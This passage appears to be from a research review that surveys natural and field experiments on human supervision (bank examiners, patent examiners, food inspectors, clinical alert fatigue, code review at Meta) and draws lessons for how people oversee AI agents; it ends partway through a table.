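Easier travel can also make people invest more without making them better informed. In *Investment in a Smaller World*, Da, Gurun and colleagues (2019) studied fund managers and other institutional investors. When air traffic between two cities grew, more institutions in one city held shares in listed companies based in the other, and their holdings became larger. In 1997, for example, an airline opened a hub in Los Angeles, which created connecting flights between San Jose and Austin. The airline's choice of Los Angeles had little to do with business prospects in those two cities.

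The extra investment did not earn better returns after adjusting for risk. Returns fell where the additional traffic came from hub openings. Companies also became more likely to buy other companies in cities that were easier to reach, but the buyers did not earn better returns. Da and colleagues conclude that air travel makes investors more familiar with distant companies without giving them an informational advantage.

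Managers who can easily visit a factory may grow fond of it and send it more money, whether or not they understand it better. This makes the extra investment Giroud found weaker evidence that visits help managers understand a factory. Fondness does not explain the rise in productivity so easily. It also does not readily explain the rise in patents at start-ups, unless investors also gave the companies they visited more money for research.

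The share-buying study is not strong evidence that closeness fails to improve oversight, though. An institution with a small holding in a listed company has little power to correct its managers. Da and colleagues also point out that monitoring can be useful without raising risk-adjusted returns. Returns may have stayed flat partly because air travel gave companies a wider range of shareholders, who could share the risk and so accept lower returns. For AI agents, the study suggests that a user's willingness to give an agent more work, like the approval rate, is a poor measure of how well the user spots its mistakes.

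### A supervision office that lost its staff

Bank supervisors are a closer match to people who oversee AI agents for safety, because their main job is to prevent harm. In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. It supervised savings and loan associations, savings banks that traditionally financed homes. The official reason for the move was that Dallas had a major airport, which would make visits easier.

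The move had the opposite effect. It happened within months, the relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 savings banks between them. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used this as a natural experiment because nothing the savings banks had done caused the staff to leave. It tests the loss of overseers more than distance, since the new office was, if anything, better placed for travel.

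Unlike the airline studies, this one measures oversight directly. Examinations fell by 28%, and the remaining ones often lasted part of a day instead of several days. Kandrac and Schlusche explain that losing the supervisors mattered so much because supervisors could judge the quality of loans and managers, and press a board of directors to change course. The examiners, a separate group, mostly checked financial reports for breaches of the rules.

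With less supervision, savings banks moved into riskier property investments, such as loans for commercial buildings and land development. These investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more, as a share of assets, than at savings banks in other districts, after adjusting for local conditions and the banks' finances. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than seven points. Savings banks' average tangible net worth, a conservative measure of their cushion against losses, was below 1% of assets at the time. Losing a fifth of an extra seven points would cost 1.4% of assets, which is more than that cushion.

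Two comparisons suggest that the region's oil boom and bust does not explain the pattern. Savings banks in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which depended just as little on oil but was in another supervisory district. Commercial banks in the same region, which faced the same economy under a different supervisor, did not show the pattern.

At the start of 1986, other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners to the region for six weeks. The build-up of extra risk stopped when they arrived. The visitors had time and authority but almost no prior knowledge of the savings banks, so a shortage of attention seems to have caused much of the extra risk. Local knowledge could still matter. The six-week effort was unusually intense, leading to more than 500 criminal referrals, and Kandrac and Schlusche think that visitors who knew the banks might have achieved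 even more.

Risky lending probably rose at least partly because deterrence weakened, since managers had less reason to expect a supervisor to object. Weaker detection or less advice could also explain the rise, because supervisors used to spot bad practices and ask for changes. The evidence on failures is more clearly about detection. Where supervision was thin, savings banks that were already insolvent stayed open longer, and their eventual failure cost the public insurance fund more.

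### Bank examiners who moved farther away

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, come closer to isolating the effect of distance. They studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks in the United States through more than 60 local offices. They used old internal telephone directories to trace when each office opened and closed. The agency tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, and merge the two. The small office's banks had usually not caused the closure, but their supervisors were now farther away.

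After the agency closed an office, the affected banks' ratio of capital (their own money available to absorb losses) to assets fell by 3.7% compared with other banks in the same metropolitan area. A bank with capital worth 8% of its assets would drop to about 7.7%. The fall began about a year after the closure and lasted more than four years. It was mostly deliberate, because the banks raised their dividends by 10% more than the others did, paying out money that could have absorbed losses. More of the affected banks failed two to three years later. When the agency opened an office, nearby banks increased their capital. State-chartered banks in the same places, which had a different primary supervisor, showed no effect from closures.

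Officials in Washington could see every bank's capital in its regular reports, wherever the bank's supervisors were based. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) suggests that nearby supervisors learn things that accounts do not capture well. Local supervisors could also grow too friendly with the banks and treat them leniently, but the results suggest that the benefits of being close outweighed this danger.

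Distance plausibly explains why closures mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they mattered at all. If distance were responsible, the effect should be larger where a closure added more driving time. Gopalan and colleagues report this pattern, but in their figures it is not statistically clear across all banks, and it is consistently clear in only one of the two size groups they examined. A merged office might also supervise differently for reasons unrelated to driving, although the researchers tried to rule this out by comparing banks under the same office.

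The effect of closures did not fade over the sample period, whereas the effect of new flights on factories weakened as communication technology improved. Better technology may therefore replace some kinds of closeness but not others. A factory manager has good reason to send headquarters accurate information about a promising project, while a bank that wants to take more risk has less reason to be open with its supervisors.

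Gopalan and colleagues measured mostly outcomes. Their most direct measure of oversight was the number of enforcement actions (formal orders against a bank), which did not clearly change. That could mean distant supervisors missed more of the additional risk, but the number of actions depends on both how much banks misbehave and how much supervisors notice, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the study. Higher dividends suggest that banks felt freer to take risks, which points to deterrence, though a nearby supervisor might also have talked banks out of those risks.

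### Software engineers who review one another's code

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied code review among engineers at a large online retailer, the nearest human equivalent to reviewing an agent's code. Engineers had to have their changes reviewed, usually by two colleagues, before adding them to the company's live code. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two headquarters buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because a new hire could not find a free desk near the rest of the team.

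When the pandemic closed the offices in 2020 and everyone worked from home, teams that had sat together lost more proximity than divided teams did. Before the closure, engineers on the teams that sat together received 1.92 more comments on each set of changes than engineers on divided teams. Afterwards, they received 0.57 more. Comparing each engineer with their own earlier record, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity reduced comments by 18.3%.

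The number of comments from people outside the team did not change in the same way, so it is unlikely that the teams sitting together had simply been working on projects that needed more discussion. The lost comments seem to have included useful ones. The researchers paid outside engineers to rate a sample of 5,377 comments, then trained a model on those ratings to assess all 174,014. The number of comments that the model predicted to be helpful, or likely to change the code, fell by more than 20%. Teammates also responded faster in code review when they sat near each other.

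Small distances had surprisingly large effects. Engineers whose teammates were a ten-minute walk away received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states. Two people in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if a third member of their team sat elsewhere. The company's teams tended to move a meeting online when one person could not attend in person, so everyone missed the conversations that would have happened before and after it.

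Unlike the figures from the airline studies, these describe the reviewing itself. They do not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained or how many the comments identified. Separate data from the return to the office are better evidence about quality. After the company asked people to come in three days a week, engineers whose teams were based together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. The researchers identified serious bugs from changes that the company immediately and completely reversed. These bugs occurred in 3.5% of cases overall, so the improvement is large.

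Reviewers may have caught more bugs before release, or the engineers may have written fewer. The researchers could not link particular comments to particular bugs, because the comment data end in 2020 and the quality data start after the offices had closed. There is good evidence that learning played a part, because engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together continued to write better code after everyone had gone remote and the difference in feedback had disappeared. The study's evidence is therefore strongest for the effect of advice.

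It is also unclear how much of the 18.3% would apply to reviews of an agent's work. Reviewers saw the same code on their screens whether they sat beside its author or at home, but distance changed how readily people talked to one another. About half of the lost feedback came from exchanges after the initial review, many of which began when the author asked a follow-up question. An agent does not need to feel at ease with a reviewer to ask one. The other half came from the reviewers' initial comments, and a similar loss seems more likely when the reviewer of an agent's code rarely speaks to the developer who commissioned it.

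Young engineers and new hires lost the most comments, while sitting near colleagues made no detectable difference for engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Reviewers apparently put extra effort into teaching junior colleagues who sat nearby. They might not do the same for an agent, particularly if they expect it to forget what they say.

Moving reviewers closer improved junior engineers' code partly because senior engineers spent time teaching them instead of doing their own work. Senior engineers, who gave the most feedback, wrote less code when they sat with their teams. This difference disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened.

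## Natural experiments on reviewers' time and workload

A reviewer who is close to the work may still have too little time to check it. In other natural experiments, distance stays the same, but reviewers differ in how long they have for each case, how much they have already done that day, or what else competes for their attention. Some of these studies also record the reviewer's own decisions, which most studies of distance could not.

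### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on each application, reading it, searching earlier patents and publications, writing up objections and dealing with the applicant's lawyer. The law presumes that an application is sound, so examiners must grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it, which makes approval more likely when they run out of time.

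In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used a rule that cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion. Unlike the overseer in the effort model, examiners do not choose how long to look, so the rule changes their time directly. The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The table shows the hours allowed in one technical field, artificial intelligence, and the change in the share of applications granted across all fields.

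| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
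| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Promotion changes more than the time examiners have, so Frakes and Wasserman had to rule out several other explanations. They compared each examiner with their own earlier record, in case lenient examiners win more promotions. Senior examiners are also unlikely to receive easier applications, because supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random.

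Experience was harder to separate from promotion. Some examiners wait much longer than others for their next promotion, so the researchers could track those who gained experience without having their review time cut. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell among examiners who stayed in the same grade. After about nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five points lower than on arrival. Experience alone seems to make examiners stricter, perhaps because they get better at building a case for rejection. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, since grant rates do not keep climbing when examiners get raises within a grade.

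Looser supervision is the most serious rival explanation. Examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone late in their careers, and might then work less hard. Grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, but supervisors may informally check less at any promotion. Frakes and Wasserman point out that rejections for obviousness declined most. These are slow, because an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. They fell by five percentage points as a share of all rejections between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 45%. A shortage of time would produce this decline, but a lazy examiner might also skip the most laborious work first. The pattern within grades is more persuasive, because supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again.

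Examiners with plenty of time might reject sound applications, so more approvals do not necessarily mean more mistakes. To test this, the researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% of the patents succeeded at both foreign offices, and those granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to do so than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The extra patents were therefore worse than the usual ones, although some may still have been valid. This study comes closer to measuring a catch rate than most of the others because it compares examiners' decisions with those of better-resourced, though imperfect, second reviewers.

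Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the overall grant rate would fall from 68% to about 54%, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They also estimate that examiners refuse roughly 46% of applications when they have GS-7 hours and 27% when they have GS-14 hours, so halving the time removes about two-fifths of refusals. After adjusting for examiners' experience, the reduction is closer to a quarter. Longer reviews would also mean a longer backlog or a bigger payroll. Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra payroll.

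### Investors with a crisis elsewhere

A patent examiner knows in advance how many hours an application will get, but an overseer with many responsibilities can also lose time without warning when something goes wrong elsewhere in the job. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt looked for this among institutional investors, such as mutual funds, that own shares in many companies (*Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, 2017).

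Imagine two similar manufacturers. The first one's main shareholder also owns a lot of bank shares, while the second one's owns none. A banking crisis gives the first shareholder a good reason to think about banks instead of manufacturing. The crisis has nothing to do with either manufacturer, so if only the first one's managers start to behave differently, their shareholder's distraction is a likely cause.

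The researchers gave every company a distraction score for each quarter. They sorted the economy into 12 industries and treated the ones with the highest and lowest share returns that quarter as attention-grabbing, leaving out the company's own industry. A company scores higher when its more important shareholders have more of their money in those industries. For example, if a company has two shareholders who matter equally, and one has 40% of its portfolio in the attention-grabbing industries while the other has nothing there, the company's score is half of 0.4, or 0.2. An earlier version of the study in Kempf's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Corporate Finance and Financial Intermediation* (2016), covers 21,872 American companies and 6,207 institutions from 1980 to 2010, and compares companies in the same industry and quarter.

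The score seems to track attention. Manconi's 2016 summary of the research reports that when it is high, a company faces fewer questions on its earnings calls and institutions make fewer proposals at shareholder meetings. A one-standard-deviation rise in distraction also makes a company 29% more likely to acquire another. Most of the additional deals are outside the buyer's line of business, and such deals can make a manager's job more prestigious or secure without helping shareholders. Companies that made acquisitions while their shareholders were distracted had worse share returns over the next three years. Their chief executives were also more likely to receive share options at suspiciously favourable times and less likely to lose their jobs after bad results.

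Companies with distracted shareholders cut their dividends more often, whereas the banks that lost their local supervisors raised theirs. In both cases, managers moved away from what the overseer wanted, because shareholders usually want managers to pay out spare cash, while bank supervisors want banks to keep money as a cushion.

Kempf's thesis suggests two ways this could happen. Deterrence may weaken, because managers notice that investors have stopped calling and take advantage of it. Or detection may weaken, because managers propose bad deals all the time and distracted investors stop fewer of them. Weaker detection would carry over more easily to AI agents. The study does not show how much of the effect comes from each.

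### Food inspectors late in the day

Reviewers also change over the course of a day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) studies health inspectors who visit restaurants and other food businesses, often several in a day. An earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), describes the data, which cover 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and one county each in Illinois and New Jersey.

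Ibanez and Toffel mainly compare visits by the same inspector to the same business at different points in the working day. They assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but do not invent them, because an inspector needs evidence to record one. They found no sign that inspectors start with the dirtiest kitchens, which would make later visits look lax. Businesses with more violations on their previous visit were, if anything, inspected very slightly later in the day.

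Inspectors recorded 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 11% fewer after three hours. They also recorded 5% fewer when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time. The online supplement by Ibanez and Toffel suggests different causes for the two declines. After hours of inspecting, inspectors spent less time on each visit and found fewer violations per hour, as one would expect if they were tired. When they were at risk of finishing late, they found violations at much the same pace but shortened the visit by about 4%, apparently because they wanted to go home.

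Inspectors also recorded about 8% more violations after visiting a business that had clearly got worse since its previous inspection, but no fewer after visiting one that had improved. Finding problems apparently makes inspectors look harder at the next business. A person who checks a reliable AI agent rarely gets that reminder, but planted test cases might provide it. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that doubling the effect of previous visits and removing the effects of the schedule would uncover 11% more violations.

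These changes are small compared with the patent results. The inspectors were trained, had a checklist of rules and rarely made more than three visits in a day. Someone who answers hundreds of permission prompts has a different kind of workload and could tire faster or slower than an inspector.

### A warning from the parole judges

The most famous study of tired decision-makers reports a far larger effect but is much less trustworthy. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, examined more than 1,000 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day, almost none by the end of a session, and about 65% again after a food break. The researchers proposed that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so they take the easier option of leaving a prisoner where they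 are.

That interpretation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, learned from people who worked in the system that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners also had a lower chance of parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

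Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, raised a problem that such an adjustment does not solve. Granting a request took the judges about seven minutes on average, and refusing one took about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can roughly tell from the file how long a case will take. The judge may hear a case that looks like a quick refusal and leave a likely approval until afterwards. The last cases before the break will then nearly all be refusals, even if the judge decides every case correctly. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the apparent effect.

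Comparing developers' approvals of agent requests across the day has the same problem, because developers may save complicated requests for the morning or clear simple ones before a meeting. The food-safety study is less vulnerable because it compares repeat visits to the same business and checks the order of visits, although that order was not randomized.

Even if judges do tire, we could not infer from their behaviour which way an AI agent's overseer would err. Ibanez and Toffel point out that an inspector must make extra effort to be strict, whereas a judge can refuse parole by preserving the status quo. A tired reviewer who drifts towards the easiest answer will therefore refuse too much in one job and approve too much in another. With permission prompts, approving is usually easier, because a refusal leaves the task unfinished.

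### Warnings that people see too often

Drug warnings in hospital software are a closer parallel to the permission prompt. They interrupt a doctor who orders a drug that may interact badly with another or that the patient may be allergic to. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings.

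Prescribers do not necessarily follow severe warnings more often. At one large teaching hospital, they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. A single combination of blood thinners set off half of all the warnings, and the software did not account for facts about the patient that would have made many of the warnings unnecessary.

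Some overrides do put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode most often at a group of American practices. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Across the studies in the 2020 review, the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so an override rate is as poor a measure of the quality of oversight as an approval rate.

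When clinicians receive more warnings, they are less likely to respond to each one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary-care clinicians for three and a half years. The software's messages included reminders about recommended care, such as tests that were due. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

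Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for such fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much to take in or cannot pick out the useful messages, and desensitisation, in which they stop responding to a message because they have seen it so often. The results partly support overload, although the number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. They do not support desensitisation, because responses to newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline. But the study did not vary the number of reminders at random. Complicated patients set off more of them, and a doctor who has already considered and rejected a reminder has little reason to accept it the next time.

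Removing useless warnings raises the share that doctors accept, but this can happen without doctors paying more attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 warnings per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of warnings by 75%, and acceptance improved. About four of the 48 warnings mattered. If all four were among the 12 that remained, the share that deserved acceptance rose from 8% to a third, so acceptance could have quadrupled even if doctors read each warning as carefully as before.

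Computer security research provides better evidence of desensitisation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller in a group whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Because the researchers varied the appearance themselves, the difference between the groups is good evidence that familiarity caused part of the decline. In a companion laboratory experiment, participants' attention to repeated warnings fell over a working week but partly recovered overnight.

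However, people do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by two web browsers. Firefox users clicked past only about a tenth of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings that a site's connection might not be secure, compared with a third for Firefox users. Part of that gap may exist because Firefox could permanently remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome users could see the same warning repeatedly. Agent software that remembers approved commands would lower its recorded approval rate in the same way, even if its users became no more careful.

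### Whether reviewers looked in the right place

The studies of patents, food safety and app warnings give good evidence that the same person checks less thoroughly when they have less time, have worked for hours or have seen many similar warnings. It is much harder to learn whether people focused their remaining attention where it mattered most.

A study that scores reviewers by the number of faults they catch can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 20 each contain a fault that would cost $50 and one contains a fault that would cost $100,000. A reviewer who skims everything and catches 15 of the small faults has a catch rate of 71% and saves $750. A reviewer who spends all the available time on the most dangerous-looking action and catches its fault has a catch rate of 5% but saves $100,000.

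Ibanez and Toffel separated critical violations, which more directly cause illness, from lesser ones. When an inspection threatened to run late, inspectors recorded about 6% fewer lesser violations but showed no clear drop in critical ones. Perhaps they kept up the important checks and cut back on the others. But the estimate for critical violations is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a drop of as much as 9%. Inspectors seem to have recorded fewer violations of both kinds after hours of earlier inspecting.

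The other designs provide less evidence about reviewers' priorities. Kempf and colleagues measured what went wrong at the companies that investors neglected, but not what investors gained by attending to the industry in trouble. A shareholder who saves a large stake in a failing bank may reasonably accept a poor acquisition elsewhere. The patent study counts a wrongly granted patent the same whether its owner uses it to block an industry or never uses it. The rising approval of agent-written code is also hard to interpret, since reviewers may be missing more faults or saving their effort for riskier changes. To tell whether reviewers are overlooking problems or setting sensible priorities, researchers would need to know how much harm each item could do, including the items that nobody examined.

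## Field experiments that made monitoring cheaper or faster

In a field experiment, researchers change the cost of monitoring themselves and decide at random who gets the cheaper version, whereas a natural experiment depends on an outside event, such as an airline opening a hub in the right city. Earlier studies found that onboard computers made American trucking more productive, but the companies that installed them may have been the ones that expected to gain the most. Random assignment removes this problem because the two groups start out alike, apart from chance differences, so a gap that opens between them later is an effect of the monitoring.

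### Trackers on Nairobi's minibuses

The owner of a minibus in Nairobi typically hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target. The driver hands over that amount and keeps any fares beyond it, like a firm repaying its investor in Townsend's model. Because the owner pays for repairs, a driver who leaves the road to get around a traffic jam collects extra fares without paying for the damage. Owners could phone their drivers, check the vehicle or occasionally post observers along the route. Commercial tracking devices cost about $600 each.

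Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted a cheaper tracker to 255 minibuses and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to its data. For six months, a mobile app showed these owners where the minibus was, how long and how far it had driven, and how many safety violations the tracker had recorded. The app did not show the day's takings, because the tracker could not count passengers. Drivers in both groups knew their vehicle had a tracker, so the experiment measures the effect of giving owners the data, not the effect of installing the tracker.

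Transit owners in Kenya with access to monitoring technology lowered their drivers' daily target by about 5%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). Their drivers took fewer risks, which cut repair costs by roughly 45% and raised the owners' profits by almost 14% by the fourth month. The drivers brought in about as much revenue as before but had to work about 10% more hours.

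Owners asked for less money once they could monitor their drivers because they could offer a lower target in exchange for careful driving. Suppose an off-road shortcut earns the driver $5 in extra fares but causes $8 of damage on average. Without the tracker, the driver takes the shortcut, and the owner can't tell whether bad driving or bad luck caused the damage. With the tracker, the owner can offer to lower the target by $5 if the driver stays on the road. The driver loses nothing, and the owner is $3 better off.

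*Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021) used a model of the contract to estimate that monitoring was worth about $41 to an owner and cost a driver about $31, mainly because the driver's work became more burdensome. Most of the owner's gain therefore came at the driver's expense. Yet 98% of drivers said they preferred working with the monitoring device, because owners trusted them more. The model may understate the value of that trust, or some drivers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

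These owners were in a good position to use the information because they paid for the damage, had only one minibus to follow, and could change the target or replace the driver the next day. Writing for the World Bank, Kelley points out that managers elsewhere may not know what to do with extra information, or may have no credible way to punish bad behavior.

Owners also had less reason to act on dangers to other people, because a near miss with a pedestrian, unlike a broken axle, usually costs the owner nothing. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), found that giving owners the data did not by itself make driving safer, but adding cash incentives for drivers did. A company that deploys an AI agent could likewise use better logs to prevent its own losses while overlooking harm to outsiders.

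The app reported a shortcut only after the driver had taken it, so most of the benefit probably came from deterrence and the new contract terms, not from detection. The 45% fall in repair costs is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many of an AI agent's mistakes people would catch with the help of a cheaper log.

### Phone calls to farmers

Government officials may have less incentive to act than the bus owners, because most failures do not cost them money personally. In the Indian state of Telangana, a public programme transferred nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. In *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) randomly selected areas where officials were told that their delivery of the payments would be measured through phone calls to farmers. In those areas, the number of farmers who did not receive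 their money fell by 7.8%.

The monitoring cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered to farmers. That made it well worth buying, even though more than nine in ten of the farmers who would have missed out without it still did.

Officials seem to have done better because they expected someone to check. The calls also had the advantage of not relying on the officials' own reports of what they had delivered. If an AI agent reports refunding 500 customers, phoning 20 of them could reveal a failure missing from its log.

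### Information that officials used or undermined

Someone still has to notice the results of a check. Houeix (2026) points out that keeping digital records involves choosing, often implicitly, who sees the data, when, and in how much detail. In *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) studied both how information is collected and how it is presented. They evaluated a smartphone app for government inspectors who visit rural clinics in Pakistan. Inspectors had to submit photographs with the time and location of each visit, which made visits harder to fake, and senior officials received the results immediately.

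Clinics received 104% more inspections after six months. After a year the increase was 43.8%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase. Callen and colleagues found no clear evidence that the extra inspections improved staff attendance in general.

Changing how the results were displayed had a clearer effect. The officials' online dashboard highlighted a clinic when staff absences reached a cut-off, so clinics with similar records could look different on the screen. Highlighting a clinic raised doctors' attendance there by 75%. In a 2018 version of the study, attendance rose by 18.1 percentage points from a base of only 24.5%, so doctors at highlighted clinics were still absent more than half the time.

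Officials could already see the absences, which suggests they lacked attention rather than data. Highlighting an AI agent's riskiest actions might help its overseer in the same way. But if officials took time away from other clinics to deal with the highlighted ones, the total benefit would be smaller than the comparison implies. An overseer who learned to look only at highlighted actions would also miss any harmful ones the software failed to flag.

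Even information that officials notice is useless if they do not want to act on it. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which a charity recorded whether government nurses were present at their health centres. The government agreed to punish the worst absentees. The system was extremely effective at first, but within months the local health administration was letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which absence did not count against them. After eighteen months the programme had no effect.

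J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that getting nurses to work was a low priority for the administration. Supervisors with any discretion over the penalties could quickly undermine them. The temporary rise in attendance did not bring in more patients, and the centres were seeing fewer than one patient on average at any given time.

Companies could weaken the oversight of AI agents in a similar way. Letting an agent run certain commands without asking saves time, and each addition to the list of allowed commands may look reasonable. But if developers can add a command whenever its prompts annoy them, the list may eventually exempt nearly all risky actions from the company's rule that people must approve them.

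### Shortening the wait for code review

Experiments at Meta tested ways to get software engineers to review each other's code sooner. In 2022, the company required a colleague to review every change to its code. Half of all changes waited no more than a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter waited about a day or longer.

*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes NudgeBot, a program that looked for code changes with no response for 24 hours. It predicted which reviewers were most likely to act and sent them a chat message. The main experiment lasted 28 days and included about 31,000 engineers, according to DX's newsletter summary, *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges*.

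The researchers tried to assign engineers who often reviewed one another's code to the same group. Otherwise, engineers who got reminders might also have reviewed code faster for colleagues in the comparison group, which would have hidden part of the effect.

Reminders cut the average time that changes spent waiting for reviewers by 6.8% and the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9%. The share of changes that took more than three days to close fell by about 12%. The 6.8% reduction was only just statistically significant, but the evidence for the other two results was stronger.

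Making one person responsible also sped up code review. When engineers at Meta asked a whole team for a review, each member might assume that someone else would do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a trial in which naming a recommended individual cut the wait by 11.6%. Another trial, which tried to spread work more evenly among reviewers, did not reduce the wait.

Reminders and named reviewers can help when requests go unnoticed, but they don't give reviewers more time. If reviewers are already working at capacity, these measures may mostly change whose request comes first, which could limit their usefulness for agent-written code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents are helping to produce code faster than people can review it, and that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

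### Whether reviewers were just approving faster

A reviewer can shorten the wait by approving code without reading it. To check for this, Meta (2022) measured "eyeball time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which it expected to fall if they were rubber-stamping more changes. Eyeball time did not clearly change when engineers received reminders or when Meta named an individual reviewer. The NudgeBot researchers also found no clear change in the share of reviews finished within 24 hours, so reviewers do not seem to have neglected new requests to deal with old ones.

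These safeguards make widespread rubber-stamping unlikely, but they could miss a smaller decline because most changes never waited long enough to trigger a reminder. If a quarter of changes did, and reviewers spent 10% less time on those, average eyeball time would fall by only 2.5%. An open page also does not prove that anyone is reading it. The trials show that Meta could reduce latency without an obvious loss of attention. Most importantly, though, neither safeguard measures how many faults reviewers caught, so the trials do not show whether faster reviews caught more or fewer of them.

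Another trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool that read a reviewer's comment and proposed code to address it. When reviewers could see these AI-written fixes, changes spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent about 6% more time looking at them. Reviewers took longer because they also had the AI's code to check, which they said they felt obliged to do before accepting a change.

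Meta saw the slowdown as a problem and hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. In a second trial with this display, the slowdown disappeared. Authors applied the fixes about as often as before, to around 11% of the comments that called for a code change.

Whether the new display was an improvement depends on what reviewers had been catching. The code's author still had to accept each fix, and automated tests checked it, so review may have added little, or it may have caught mistakes that the author and the tests missed. Maddila and colleagues measured how long review took but not the faults it caught, so the trials can't show whether it was wasted effort or useful oversight.

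### Extra scrutiny for the riskiest changes

Meta has also tried slowing some reviews slightly. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues used a model to estimate how likely each change was to cause an incident. They took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly gave about half an additional recommended reviewer. An author who tried to add one of these changes to the company's code without dealing with the warning saw a message, which they could override by giving a reason.

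| Measure | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
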